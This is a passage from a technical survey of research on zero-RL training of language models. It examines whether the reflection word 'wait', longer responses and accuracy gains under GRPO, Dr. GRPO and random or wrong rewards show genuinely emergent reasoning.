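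This is better evidence about DeepSeek's own claim than anything about Qwen. Of the models the group tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the closest to a plain text predictor, yet it already produced the behaviour, and even the vocabulary, that DeepSeek later described as emerging in training. But these are examples and question-level counts, not rates of "wait" per thousand tokens, so they are compatible with DeepSeek's finding that the word spiked only late in training.

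R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model. To test whether this helps, the group took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. They split these into responses with and without self-reflection and compared their accuracy. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

This is fairer than counting phrases in right and wrong answers, because it compares responses to the same question. It still can't show that a particular recheck was useless. If the model tends to recheck after making a mistake, the reflective responses start from a worse position, so equal accuracy would mean the rechecks had helped. Liu and colleagues also say that reflection may help during training by leading the model to try more approaches, even where it doesn't raise accuracy afterwards.

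### Planting errors during pretraining

Researchers can separate noticing a mistake from fixing it by supplying the mistake. Essential AI did this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using OLMo-2, a family of open models with published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from throughout pretraining. The researchers had a stronger model insert small slips into worked solutions to questions, leading to wrong answers. They then added "Wait," to the end of each faulty solution and let an OLMo-2 checkpoint continue. In a harder version, the faulty solution was the checkpoint's own earlier attempt.

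The researchers ran both versions on 40 checkpoints and six sets of questions covering mathematics, code, logic and trivia, for a total of 240 combinations. The checkpoint recovered at least once from errors planted by another model in 231 combinations, and from its own errors in 154. Recovering at least once is a low bar when a set contains thousands of items, as the altered GSM8K set does. The trend with planted errors is more convincing, because accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. Even the earliest checkpoints sometimes recovered. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 198 billion tokens continued one faulty solution with "Wait, we forgot the cow!"

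When the models worked with their own errors, more pretraining made them much more likely to write that something was wrong, but not much better at correcting it. On GSM8K, pretraining compute had a correlation of 0.75 with how often the model explicitly acknowledged a mistake, but only 0.26 with how often it reached the right answer. On TriviaQA, the two figures were 0.73 and 0.09. The test exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it keeps only questions that every checkpoint of a given model size had failed.

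The study defines "implicit reflection" so loosely that it inflates the models' results. It counts any correct answer after a planted error, even if the model ignored the faulty solution and solved the question afresh. The figures for explicit reflection are more reliable. A language model assigned those labels, and when the researchers checked them against human labels, at least 95% of the cases it flagged were genuine, though it missed between a quarter and two fifths of all genuine cases.

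They also tested how much the added word mattered. On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, they ended the faulty solution with nothing, with "Wait,", or with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," followed a simple mixture:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of responses in which the model explicitly acknowledges an error after "Wait,". $\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}}$ is its accuracy when the prompt states that a mistake was made, and $\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$ is its accuracy from implicit reflection when the prompt adds nothing. As an invented example, if the model acknowledges an error 40% of the time and the two accuracies are 50% and 10%, the formula gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26%. Under this formula, "Wait," improves accuracy only when it leads the model to acknowledge an error.

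However, the researchers wrote that "Wait," themselves, and the model only had to respond to it. Kou and colleagues report that the OLMo-2 7B base model, on its own, writes the word about 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, or roughly once every 6,000 tokens.

Zhu and colleagues got a similar result from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They took solutions written by a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses, cut each off just before a "wait", and had the base model continue. The base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, up from 0.6% when it worked alone. The fine-tuned model did so almost every time. The base model's internal activations just before a reflection also separated clearly from those at similar points where none followed.

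The supplied opening was already in the style of a reasoning model, and a model trained to continue text will pick up some of that style. The jump to 18.6% therefore shows that the base model can produce this kind of text when the context encourages it, but it doesn't measure how often the base model doubts itself.

### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They compiled results for 120 released or final models, mainly from responses to MATH-500 problems, and counted every spelling of the word. They treated "wait" as absent if it appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, or roughly once in 27 responses of about 750 tokens each.

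They then looked at zero-RL runs that started from a base model without the word. They counted 18 runs on nine base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and mostly Qwen2.5. In 17 of them "wait" stayed absent after training, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. (That is the median of those 17 runs. With the remaining run included, the published scores give 41.4.)

| Model | Training | MATH-500, before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
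|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Kou and colleagues' own run | zero-RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | zero-RL on Qwen3-4B | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on R1's responses, from Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | late pretraining on selected data | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
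| OLMo-3 7B, RL-Zero | zero-RL on the OLMo-3 base | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Unhelpful prompts inflate the gains in the accuracy column by lowering the starting scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 16.9 here, compared with 69.0 with no template. Kou and colleagues acknowledge this effect for the 32B run. Poor prompts don't explain the absence of "wait", though, because Qwen2.5-14B solved 67% of the problems under another group's prompt and still never wrote the word.

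After training, the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Hu and colleagues reported a rise in correct "reflection" responses during their 7B run, but the 7B model they released doesn't write "wait" at all. In Kou and colleagues' own Qwen2.5-Math runs, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace "wait" either. Nearly all the occurrences of sentence openings on their list were "however".

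Several released models scored far below their published accuracy in the re-evaluation. Kou and colleagues added a counting rule midway that drops any run that reached less than half its published score or overran the length limit too often. A rule added after some results are in can bias a count, but they made this one before re-evaluating anything, and without it the result is 22 of 23.

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that did not write "wait", and 13 of them went on to write it. The comparison is cleanest for Qwen2.5-32B, which several groups trained in different ways. Zero-RL left its rate of "wait" under 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, while fine-tuning on R1's responses raised it to 3.25. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained from an undisclosed starting set and then with reinforcement learning, reached 4.42. The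 fourteenth model, from NVIDIA, mostly began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

### The exception

General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B is the only run in which zero-RL introduced the word "wait." The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Under other sampling settings, the rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.37.

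This is a modest counterexample, since 0.29 is less than a tenth of the rate in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, because Alibaba raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data in one stage of Qwen3's pretraining. Nobody outside Alibaba can check whether that data included reasoning traces. With the same recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B ended at 0.04, just under the threshold. When Kou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their own recipe, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and ended at 0.03, so the base model alone doesn't explain the exception.

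It does show that reinforcement learning can make a very rare word common enough to notice, presumably because the few responses that contained it earned more reward than the rest. This may have happened with R1-Zero, since its base model could already write "wait" and it trained for far longer than any of the small runs. Kou and colleagues didn't measure DeepSeek-V3-Base, and they note that reinforcement learning at that scale is still untested.

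### Two counts that barely overlap

The pilot study left out "wait" and counted rarer phrases such as "recheck" and "rethink". Kou and colleagues tracked "wait" and a list of openings that includes "hmm" and "let me check" but not "rethink". The same Qwen2.5 base model can therefore appear reflective in one study and unreflective in the other without contradiction. Qwen2.5 models sometimes go back over a step before any reinforcement learning. They don't write the long, halting traces associated with R1, in which "wait" appears every few hundred tokens, and in most runs zero-RL doesn't teach them to.

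In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using one question repeatedly. They report that its responses to test questions became more accurate and used self-reflective terms more often. Kou and colleagues include a model released from this work among their 17 runs without "wait", so "wait" can't have accounted for much of the increase in those terms.

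Reflection did increase in both Open-Reasoner-Zero and the one-example work, but a reader who has seen R1's transcripts will picture something quite different from what these models wrote. A paper that reports an increase should name the words it counted, give the base model's rate for each, and print some of the passages.

### Mid-training and what training does to an inherited word

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every stage of OLMo-3's training, so outsiders can see when the word "wait" becomes common. It occurs about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens through the main part of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a late stage on selected data. Kou and colleagues attribute the increase to thinking traces in that data. They base this on the timing, since they didn't retrain the model without the traces.

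Rechecking increased less than use of the word did. Ten annotators judged 2 of the 27 occurrences from before mid-training reflective, and 15 of the 27 from after it. Kou and colleagues had decided in advance to call the uses after mid-training reflective only if the share reached 75%, and it was 56%.

The Allen Institute then ran zero-RL on the finished base model, a run it calls RL-Zero. The rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens rose from about 5 to a peak of 17, and was 12.68 in the released model. A researcher who plotted only this run would see the word's frequency more than double during reinforcement learning and might report that reflection had emerged. The curve looks much like DeepSeek's, but for this model the stage before reinforcement learning is public.

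The model also used "wait" differently after training. For one problem that the model solved throughout training, Kou and colleagues counted 10 occurrences in the base model's solution and 36 in the trained model's, which was only about a quarter longer. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?" The trained model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was not in doubt. Some of the increase is probably a verbal habit that happened to appear in successful responses.

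The rise also depends on the sampling temperature and the training recipe. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses hit the length limit. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with GRPO and no penalty for drifting from the reference model, the rate ended at 0.81 times its starting value, while the Allen Institute's run had reached 1.58 times by the same step.

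Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", which brought the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. They then trained the model with GRPO for 400 steps. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not appear in about 3 million tokens.

Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had exceeded the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so "Wait," might have disappeared because training favoured short responses. But the word also disappeared in a second run with a limit of 8,192 tokens. For this model, responses containing "Wait," evidently weren't the ones that earned the reward.

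All four of the newer Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, already write "wait", a word R1 uses often, between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens. Anyone who repeats the 2025 experiments on these models will therefore find the word at step 0, before reinforcement learning begins.

### Whether "wait" still signals a mistake

More uses of "wait" could mean better error detection or only a looser habit. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checking whether a "wait" followed within two sentences. The hit rate (HR) is how often it followed an error, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is how often it followed correct steps. Signal detection theory turns the pair into two numbers:

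$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}),\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into its position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the word separates errors from correct steps better. A lower $c$ means the model writes the word more readily in either case.

Before RL-Zero, "wait" followed 47.1% of the inserted errors and 19.9% of the correct openings, which gives $d'$ = 0.77 and $c$ = 0.46. After training, it followed 73.7% of the errors and 25.4% of the correct openings, which gives $d'$ = 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29 and $c$ of about 0.01. The trained model writes "wait" more often whether or not there is an error, but it is also considerably better at distinguishing errors from correct openings.

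Kou and colleagues predicted that the word would lose its connection to errors, but they report that it didn't. This is some of the better evidence that zero-RL improves more than vocabulary. However, they tested only one model, on arithmetic errors they had inserted, and didn't measure whether the model then fixed them.

### When a language model does the counting

Since words are a crude measure, many groups have a language model read the responses and label the rechecks. Kou and colleagues tested two such judges on 60 sentences from OLMo-3, taken from the base model and from late in RL-Zero. The panel of annotators labelled the same sentences without seeing the judges' answers. Each figure is the estimated share of sentences that revise an earlier step:

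| Who labelled the sentences | Base model | Late in RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

A researcher relying on the first judge would have reported that training halved the rate of revision, but the annotators found that it rose about twelvefold. The first judge's overall agreement with the annotators was passable. It scored 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the second judge scored 0.71. Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the true rate behind the annotators' 15.9% could plausibly be anything from 4% to 36%, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

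A judge that makes the same mistakes throughout training still gets the trend right, even though its counts are wrong. This judge overcounted revisions heavily in the base model's text but not in the trained model's, which distorted the trend. Checking a judge therefore requires hand-labelled samples from before and after training. Labels from the trained model alone would have missed the problem, because the judge's rate there, 12.9%, is close to the annotators' 15.9%.

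## Reading a rise in response length

Papers that report emergent reasoning usually plot response length next to accuracy, and both rise. Length looks like good evidence of reasoning because the reward doesn't depend on it. If a model writes longer solutions anyway, the simplest explanation is that longer solutions are more often correct, perhaps because they contain rechecks and second attempts. Hu and colleagues call the sudden jump in their curves a "step moment".

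Responses can also get longer because the model repeats itself, fails to stop, or trains on an objective that penalises long wrong answers too lightly.

### The Countdown run

TinyZero and SimpleRL-Zero had both produced an oddly shaped length curve, which fell early in training and then surged while the reward kept rising. Other researchers attributed the surge to the aha moment. In their pilot study, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause by training the Qwen2.5-3B base model on Countdown with GRPO. Given the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 19, for example, the model could answer 3 × 8 − 5. The reward had three levels:

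- 0 if the program couldn't find an answer in the required format
- 0.1 if the answer was in the right format but wrong
- 1 if it was in the right format and correct

The 0.1 is easy to earn, since the model only has to finish within the token limit and put something between the answer tags. GRPO also gives this reward more weight than its size suggests. If none of eight responses is correct and four are properly formatted, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the formatted responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Four correct answers and four wrong ones would give the same advantages. If one of the four formatted responses is correct, it gets +2.62, the other three fall below the group average to −0.20, and the unformatted ones get −0.51.

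The run followed this pattern. Before step 88, the format reward dominated. Long wrong responses became rarer, and the average length fell sharply. From step 88, the model increasingly earned the full reward by trying more combinations of numbers, so its correct responses got longer. It also wrote a greater number of wordy, unproductive rechecks, which added to the surge in average length.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training turns superficial self-reflection, which the base model already had, into self-reflection that works. Their grouping of responses by reward supports their account of the early fall in length, because it ties the fall to formatting. The later rise still partly fits the original interpretation, since the model did succeed by retrying more. But this was one run on a puzzle that almost requires trial and error, so the result may not hold for algebra. GRPO itself may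 also have lengthened the failed attempts, for reasons the group worked out six weeks later.

### Longer responses without more rechecking

The group also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 MATH problems, following SimpleRL-Zero. Response length fell for about 1,700 gradient steps and then rose, but the total number of reflective words did not rise and fall with it. That total should grow with length even if the model's habits stay the same, so this is fairly strong evidence that the extra text wasn't mainly rechecking. However, the group expected the run to take about 14 days on a single machine and published before it finished, when it had covered the equivalent of 48 training steps in SimpleRL-Zero.

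Zeng and colleagues studied ten base models, nine of which wrote longer responses after training. They had GPT-4o label four behaviours in answers to OlympiadBench questions: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, these behaviours were already common before training and barely changed. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from almost none to about half of responses, rising along with response length. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B verified and enumerated cases three to four times as often after training. Longer responses therefore came with a change in behaviour in some models, but much less so in the larger Qwen2.5 models that most replications used.

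A language model assigned the labels, and such judges can get a trend wrong. Zeng and colleagues read some of the DeepSeek-Math responses themselves and found real checks that used none of the words on their keyword list, which explains why the keyword count stayed flat while the judge's count rose. They don't report the judge's accuracy before and after training.

They also found that the rise in length was misleading for Mistral-7B-v0.1, whose responses grew longer because it produced incoherent text in several languages until it hit the length limit. To detect such cases, they plotted the share of responses cut off at the limit (the clip ratio) and the average length of responses that ended normally. For most models, fewer than 5% of responses were cut off, so their responses weren't growing longer just because the models failed to stop.

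Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the exception to the growth in length. Its average score on six tests rose from 37.2 to 59.5, while its responses that ended normally stayed about the same length. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its limit of about 4,000 tokens left little room for longer responses and that the training problems were too easy for it. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) reports that, on most tests, responses from both Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to get shorter during training, and attributes this to redundant rechecking in the starting models.

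Whether responses get longer or shorter during training also depends on the training questions. When Zeng and colleagues trained the general Qwen2.5-7B on their easiest set, its responses got shorter, but when they used their harder set, its responses got longer.

### GRPO's length bias

GRPO's objective divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, $|o_i|$. At the start of an update, every probability ratio $\rho$ is 1 and the clip has no effect. Leaving aside the drift penalty and the averaging over the group, a small increase in the ratio of one token changes the objective by

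$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

per unit of increase. This is the push on that token. In the group of eight with two correct responses, it works out as follows:

| Response | Advantage | Push per token at 100 tokens | Push per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of the short one. Among correct answers, it encourages the short one more. A model can therefore reduce its penalties by writing longer wrong answers.

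In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues show that the division has no basis in the quantity that training is supposed to maximise, the expected reward. The gradient of the expected reward, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(o_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi(o_t)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$, and $b$ is a baseline such as the group's average reward. Subtracting $b$ reduces noise without changing the average direction. The sum appears because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Every token therefore gets the full weight $R-b$, however long the response is.

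Dividing by length replaces that weight with $(R-b)/|o|$, which has the same effect as changing the reward. With a baseline of 0.25, a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.0025 if it is 100 tokens long and −0.00025 if it is 1,000 tokens long. A model can therefore improve this score by padding its wrong answers, without solving any more problems.

The net effect depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that high accuracy tends to shorten responses and low accuracy tends to lengthen them. It argues that this bias is not very significant in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance within a step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, where responses tend to shrink.

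*R²PO* (2026) reports a small measurement that fits the predicted direction. On 100 GSM8K questions, a GRPO-trained model's wrong answers averaged 295 tokens, up from 281 at an early checkpoint, while its correct answers stayed at 212. This 5% increase was measured on few wrong answers, so it doesn't establish that the bias is large.

The problem can also affect papers that say they used PPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues inspected the PPO code in five public projects and found that all five did. Two of them were SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose rising length curves had supported the claim of emergence. Liu and colleagues speculate that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

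### Dr. GRPO

The correction, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation:

$$J_i=\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\tilde A_i\big),\qquad \tilde A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

In the same group of eight, every token of a correct response now gets +0.75 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25, whether the response has 100 tokens or 1,000. The standard deviation is removed because dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, where nearly all or nearly none of the responses are correct and the standard deviation is smallest. In code, the sum can still be divided by a constant such as the token limit, which only rescales the update.

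Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, using the R1 template and MATH training questions. Length rose with reward under both algorithms. Under GRPO it kept rising after the reward had begun to level off, but under Dr. GRPO it did not. Wrong answers on the five tests were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. The results were similar for a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining. Accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

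The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is the best evidence that the algorithm lengthens responses, because only the objective changed. The algorithm's bias isn't the whole explanation, though, since responses under Dr. GRPO still got longer at first. Zeng and colleagues had also dropped the division by each response's length, and nine of their ten models still produced longer responses.

The correction reduces bias but makes gradients noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). That makes sense, because a 1,000-token response now contributes ten times as many full-weight terms as a 100-token one.

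### R1-Zero's correct answers also got longer

Liu and colleagues measured how long the responses of DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero were on 500 MATH questions, leaving out those cut off at the limit. The lengths are in characters:

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and wrong answers both grew about eightfold, and wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones before and after training. If the length bias had driven most of the growth, one would expect wrong answers to have grown by a larger factor than correct ones. The table doesn't rule the bias out, because a model can't identify its wrong answers in advance, and a habit learned from them could spread to the rest. The wrong answers after training also probably come from harder questions. Still, R1-Zero's long solutions seem to be more than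 padded wrong answers.

### Vision-language models

Models that read images as well as text provide evidence that response length and reflection do correlate. Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, trained Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on two sets of mathematics problems with diagrams, running each of the four combinations three times. They measured the share of responses containing at least one of fifteen words, including "recheck", "wait" and "verify". This share correlated strongly with response length in all four combinations.

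However, a longer response is more likely to contain a given word even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If one of the listed words turns up by chance once every 2,000 tokens, about 14% of 300-token responses would contain one, compared with about 26% of 600-token responses. The reflection share would nearly double because of length alone. Kou and colleagues avoided this problem for "wait" by using a rate per 1,000 tokens. The same effect weakens Hu and colleagues' finding that correct responses containing reflection were consistently longer than the average response.

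Ma and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so this wasn't zero-RL, and their loss also divided by response length. Response length varied considerably between random seeds late in training. In two of the four combinations, response length fell while accuracy improved. In another, the share of reflective responses rose while their accuracy stayed between 20 and 30%. Most of the improvement came from responses without reflective words.

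Response length and the use of reflective words were also correlated in a text-only model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one question, reflective words increased after about 1,250 steps, as length increased. When they trained it on 1,200 questions, both fell slightly. Liu and colleagues started from the same base model and found that length and reflective words did not change together, so the relationship depends on the training run.

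### When extra length helps

A length curve shows that the average number of tokens changed. To learn why, a reader needs separate lengths for correct, wrong and cut-off responses, the exact loss the code used, and results from several seeds. Testing whether the extra tokens help requires a different experiment.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports results from training many versions of three models under matched conditions, varying how strongly training discouraged long responses. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The best length-penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with responses of over 12,000 tokens.

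They also sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was correct. By this measure, accuracy kept improving as responses got longer, even where the ordinary score had stopped rising, because the individual answers also became more varied. If five of ten samples give the correct answer and the other five all differ, the most common answer is right, but the ordinary score for that question is only 50%. For these models, the extra tokens did improve the reasoning in one sense, which a plot of ordinary accuracy against length would not show.

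## Training with random and wrong rewards as a control

Accuracy may rise during zero-RL for reasons other than the reward, although researchers usually credit the reward because it is the only part of the loop that depends on whether the answers are right. Training also pushes the model towards text that it wrote itself, under one fixed prompt, using an algorithm with its own biases. Researchers can separate these effects from the effect of the reward with a control run. They train the same model on the same questions for the same number of steps, but assign rewards that don't depend on whether the answers are right. If accuracy rises nearly as much in the control, the original gain is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

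Shao and colleagues built *Spurious Rewards* around this control. They released the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026, and published it at ICML 2026.

### Five rewards

They trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems with answers. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 questions, or 1,024 in all, and a program gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. Every run lasted 300 steps with the same settings and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Only the rule for earning the 1 changed:

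- Correct answer: the response matches the reference answer, as in ordinary RLVR.
- Majority vote: before training, the model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label, right or wrong. A response earns the reward by matching it.
- Format: the response contains a `\boxed{}` with something inside, whatever that is.
- Wrong label: the researchers keep only the questions whose majority-vote label is wrong, and reward responses that match the wrong label.
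- Coin toss: every response has a 50% chance of earning the reward, whatever it contains.

Even the wrong-label reward carries some useful information. Shao and colleagues point out that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so a response that reaches one has probably got much of the reasoning right. The reward also favours responses with answers the program can extract, since a response can't match any label without one. Their slides add that a few of the "wrong" labels are variants of the correct answer that the answer extractor failed to recognise. This run also trains on different questions from the others, because it keeps only those the model tends to get wrong.

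Wu and colleagues also tested an inverted reward, which gives 1 to every response marked wrong and 0 to every response marked right. This is closer to real misinformation than a coin-toss reward is. For most purposes, the coin toss is the cleanest control because the reward does not depend on the response.

### Gains on Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues report these gains after 300 steps, smoothed over ten steps:

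| Reward | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Wrong label | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format | 13.8 | 63.2 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The correct-answer reward raised the score by 7.7 points more, or about 39 of the 500 problems. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 2.7 points, so the gap is probably real, though this estimate ignores any variation between training runs.

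The order at the bottom of the table depends on when training stops. At step 150, Shao and colleagues report scores of 71.4 for the format run and 65.0 for the coin-toss run. By step 300, the format run had dropped about eight points and the coin-toss run had risen about six. The runs with correct answers, majority votes and wrong labels barely changed between those steps.

Random rewards also worked slowly on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took more than 100 steps to raise its accuracy, while the other rewards did so within 50, and they gained only 4.9 points on AMC. On AIME 2024, the 7B model gained 15.3 points when rewarded for correct answers and 10.2 or 10.3 points, about three problems out of thirty, with format, wrong-label or random rewards. On AIME 2025, which the model can't have seen, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage and the other rewards added little.

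(The text of the first version gives AMC gains for the format, wrong-label and coin-toss rewards that are identical to the MATH-500 gains, to the decimal. This looks like a copying mistake.)

Shao and colleagues then varied the probability of a reward. At 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 15 to 20 points on MATH-500, though it took longer at some settings. At 0.001, on average only about one of the 1,024 responses in each step earns a reward, and in roughly a third of the steps none does. It's hard to see how such rare, random rewards could teach a model mathematics. At a probability of zero, accuracy didn't change, as expected.

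### Other models

They repeated the five runs on eight more models, and the results were much less dramatic.

The general Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, gained clearly from every reward except the coin toss. The large gains from random rewards were therefore a feature of Qwen2.5-Math, not of the whole Qwen family. The general 1.5B model started at 3.0%, or 15 of 500 problems, so a reward that only taught it to finish and box its answers could have raised its score substantially.

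Of the two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, the base model, OLMo2-7B, started at 9.0, and OLMo2-7B-SFT, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, started at 21.4. Only rewarding correct answers significantly improved either model. The format and wrong-label rewards made the fine-tuned model worse.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8, improved when rewarded for correct answers or for matching the majority vote, but not with the other rewards. The remaining Llama models (the 3.1-8B and 3.2-3B base models and the instruct version of 3.2-3B) gained little from the spurious rewards or lost accuracy.

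They also tried three models already trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely improved under any reward, including the correct one. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built on Llama-3.1-8B, improved slightly on MATH-500 when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen instruct models had already gained what they could from earlier training.

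Each model family seems to respond to spurious rewards in its own way, which Shao and colleagues attribute to pretraining data shared within the family. Smaller models also benefited less, perhaps because they retain less from pretraining. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other families, though, because the researchers did their initial experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same learning rate, group size and number of steps for all the models. Some of the flat curves may come from settings that didn't suit the model.

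Rewarding OLMo2 at random did not improve it, but rewarding correct answers did, so the improvement must depend on the reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same comparison leaves most of the improvement unexplained.

### Training on one example

The control also helps with two methods that had seemed to show how little supervision a model needs.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question, its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7. Training on 1,209 questions gave the same MATH-500 score, and training on two gave 74.8. Almost every question they tried on its own added 30 points or more, unless it was so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

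One training question asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, but the label in the data is 12.8. In 128 samples, the untrained model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of responses and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training therefore rewarded the less accurate answer, which the model rarely gave, and still worked. The model could already do all the steps before the cube root.

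There are other signs that the model learned very little from the question. By step 100, it was solving its one training question nearly every time, so most groups of responses were entirely correct and gave no training signal. Its average test score still rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Wang and colleagues also find that much of the gain, whether from a single question or the full set, may come from fixing the format of the answers. Liu and colleagues report that the same base model scores 61.8 with no template. Measured from that score, the gain would be 11.8 points instead of 37.6.

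They also trained with no reward, keeping only the entropy bonus, a term in the objective that makes the model's choice of tokens more varied. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 27.4 points on MATH-500, and they report similar gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The Llama result counts against the view that only Qwen models improve without a useful reward.

Shao, Wang and colleagues trained all ten of their models on the sail question alone for 100 steps. This worked well on the Qwen models, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points, 4.6 more than it gained with random rewards. With few exceptions, models from other families did not improve.

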